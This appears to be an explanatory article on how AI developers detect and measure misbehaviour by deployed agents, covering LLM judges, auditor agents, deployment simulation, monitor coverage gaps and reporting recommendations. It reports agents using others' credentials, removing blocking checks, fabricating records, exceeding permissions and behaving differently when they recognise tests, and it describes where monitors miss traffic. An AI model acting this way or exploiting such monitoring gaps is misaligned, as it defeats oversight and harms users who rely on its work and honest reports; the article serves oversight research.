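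One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data but didn't make clear whether they meant certain cells or entire rows. The assistant's code deleted entire rows, and the user reported that all their data was gone. The mistake would have been hard to detect without that report, because the request could be read as asking for entire rows to be deleted.

This method finds cases worth investigating but can't measure how many it misses, because people won't complain if they never notice that an agent has exceeded its task. A bookkeeping agent working overnight may get no reaction until the accounts are due. Here, corrections to the agent's work might be a better signal than the user's mood. If the bookkeeper often has to reverse the same kind of entry, the wholesaler should look at what the agent did before each reversal.

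Sheahan tested the judges on a labelled set of harmless and problematic conversations, some real and some written by testers. More capable models did better, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of real problems that the judge finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge with 60% precision and 90% recall would have an F1 score of 0.72. The judges' precision and F1 scores would be lower in everyday use because the evaluation set contained a larger share of problematic conversations than real traffic does.

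OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which alter tasks and environments, observe how a model responds, and adjust their next attempt based on the result. OpenAI says the agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its monitor flags these failures.

A successful search shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs. If an auditor agent tries 10,000 variations of a task and finds 30 failures, 0.3% is only the success rate of that search. Another search with more computing power might find 300. An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong places.

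### Whether test results hold in production

In any test with artificial tasks, a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. It may behave worse as well as better, though better behaviour is the more obvious worry. In a recent OpenAI study, models with high rates of metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about what a test is looking for, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, and its experiments suggest that what a model thinks a test is for can help explain the difference.

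Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in production, so the test was useful for ranking models even though its rates were wrong. For example, one model might exceed its permissions in 20% of tests and 4% of real tasks, and another in 10% of tests and 2% of real tasks. The wholesaler could rely on the test to choose the second model, but if it used the test to predict the number of off-task actions, its estimate would be five times too high.

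Deployment simulation tries to reduce the difference by starting from real work. For agents, it works as follows:

1. The developer takes a set of real conversations and removes information that identifies the users.
2. It gives the model being tested the same context that the original agent had at some point in the session.
3. The new model continues the task and makes its own tool calls.
4. A separate language model simulates the results, using a snapshot of the project's files and the tool calls and results from the original session.
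5. The developer compares what different models did from the same starting point.

The simulated results are necessary because the new model may make a call that the original agent never made. If the wholesaler's old agent searched the ledger for invoice 57 and the new one searches for invoice 58, the recording contains no result for the new search, so the simulator has to produce one that fits the rest of the ledger.

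If the simulated data is inconsistent, the new agent may notice. It might find that the payments in one search don't add up to the total in another, and conclude that the ledger isn't real. OpenAI says that models are getting better at spotting such inconsistencies, so a simulation that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. OpenAI plans to keep checking whether simulation results predict behaviour in live use.

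The wholesaler doesn't need a simulator for this, since it can give the new agent a working copy of the whole ledger. Simulation is more useful for systems that are too large or too sensitive to copy.

Observing agents in production also has limits. OpenAI notes that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, researchers can't see what the agent would have done next. The rates also reflect the work OpenAI's researchers do, so they may not apply to a business that uses agents for bookkeeping.

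### From an off-task action to a response

A monitor's miss rate covers only one of the points where a company can fail to catch an off-task action. The monitor has to be running, a flagged case has to get through any later filters, and a person has to recognise it. Suppose a company plants 1,000 failures across all its agents' work:

| Stage | Share that passes | Failures remaining |
|---|---|---|
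| The monitor covers the work | 95% | 950 |
| The monitor flags the failure | 90% | 855 |
| Later filters send it to a person | 80% | 684 |
| The person escalates it | 75% | 513 |

If the company published only the 90%, a reader might think that it missed one failure in ten. In fact it missed almost half.

GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag planted attacks but not how many of those attacks reach human review after the later filters.

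Gaps in a monitor's coverage can matter even when they make up a tiny share of traffic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of traffic, but points out that the monitors did not run on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident. It also reports that a pilot assessment by METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all calls by subagents and did not cover agent traffic outside Claude Code.

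In a similar exercise at OpenAI, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring and found "a number of novel vulnerabilities", according to METR's website. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed. The exercise tested the system as it was on 21 July, before OpenAI expanded it. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems and is still working on one.

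The number of vulnerabilities isn't a miss rate, but the result shows that outsiders can find faults that the company's own tests missed. OpenAI's coverage has also changed since then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

### What developers should report

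GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge how well offline monitoring works from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. (Offline monitoring means reviewing actions after the agent has taken them.) As far as GovAI knows, no other company has published anything about its own. It recommends that developers report:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of planted attacks that the system sends to human review
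- the share of those that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

Its fifth recommendation is to make the planted attacks resemble real ones, because the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

Reporting coverage separately for each type of deployment would make gaps easier to see. Monitoring can cover more than 99.9% of all traffic and still leave out a small but dangerous set of evaluations. Models could learn from published figures how closely developers watch them, but a model that knows the overall share still doesn't know whether a particular action is monitored. Developers could also give exact details to an outside assessor in private.

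Reported times to detection should reflect the slow cases, which a median can hide. If a monitor detects nine attacks in 15 minutes each and a tenth after two weeks, the median is 15 minutes but the average is about 34 hours. Attacks that the monitor never detects have no detection time, so the developer has to report them separately.

These figures would be more informative if developers also reported how many cases each one is based on and whether they had used those cases to improve the monitor. A 95% catch rate on planted attacks is much stronger evidence if the monitor caught 950 of 1,000 new attacks than if it caught 19 of 20 that developers had already used to improve it.

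Developers can also publish individual failures. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Other developers can use these reports to test their own monitors, but once they adjust a monitor to catch a particular failure, that failure becomes a less useful test of whether the monitor would catch new ones.
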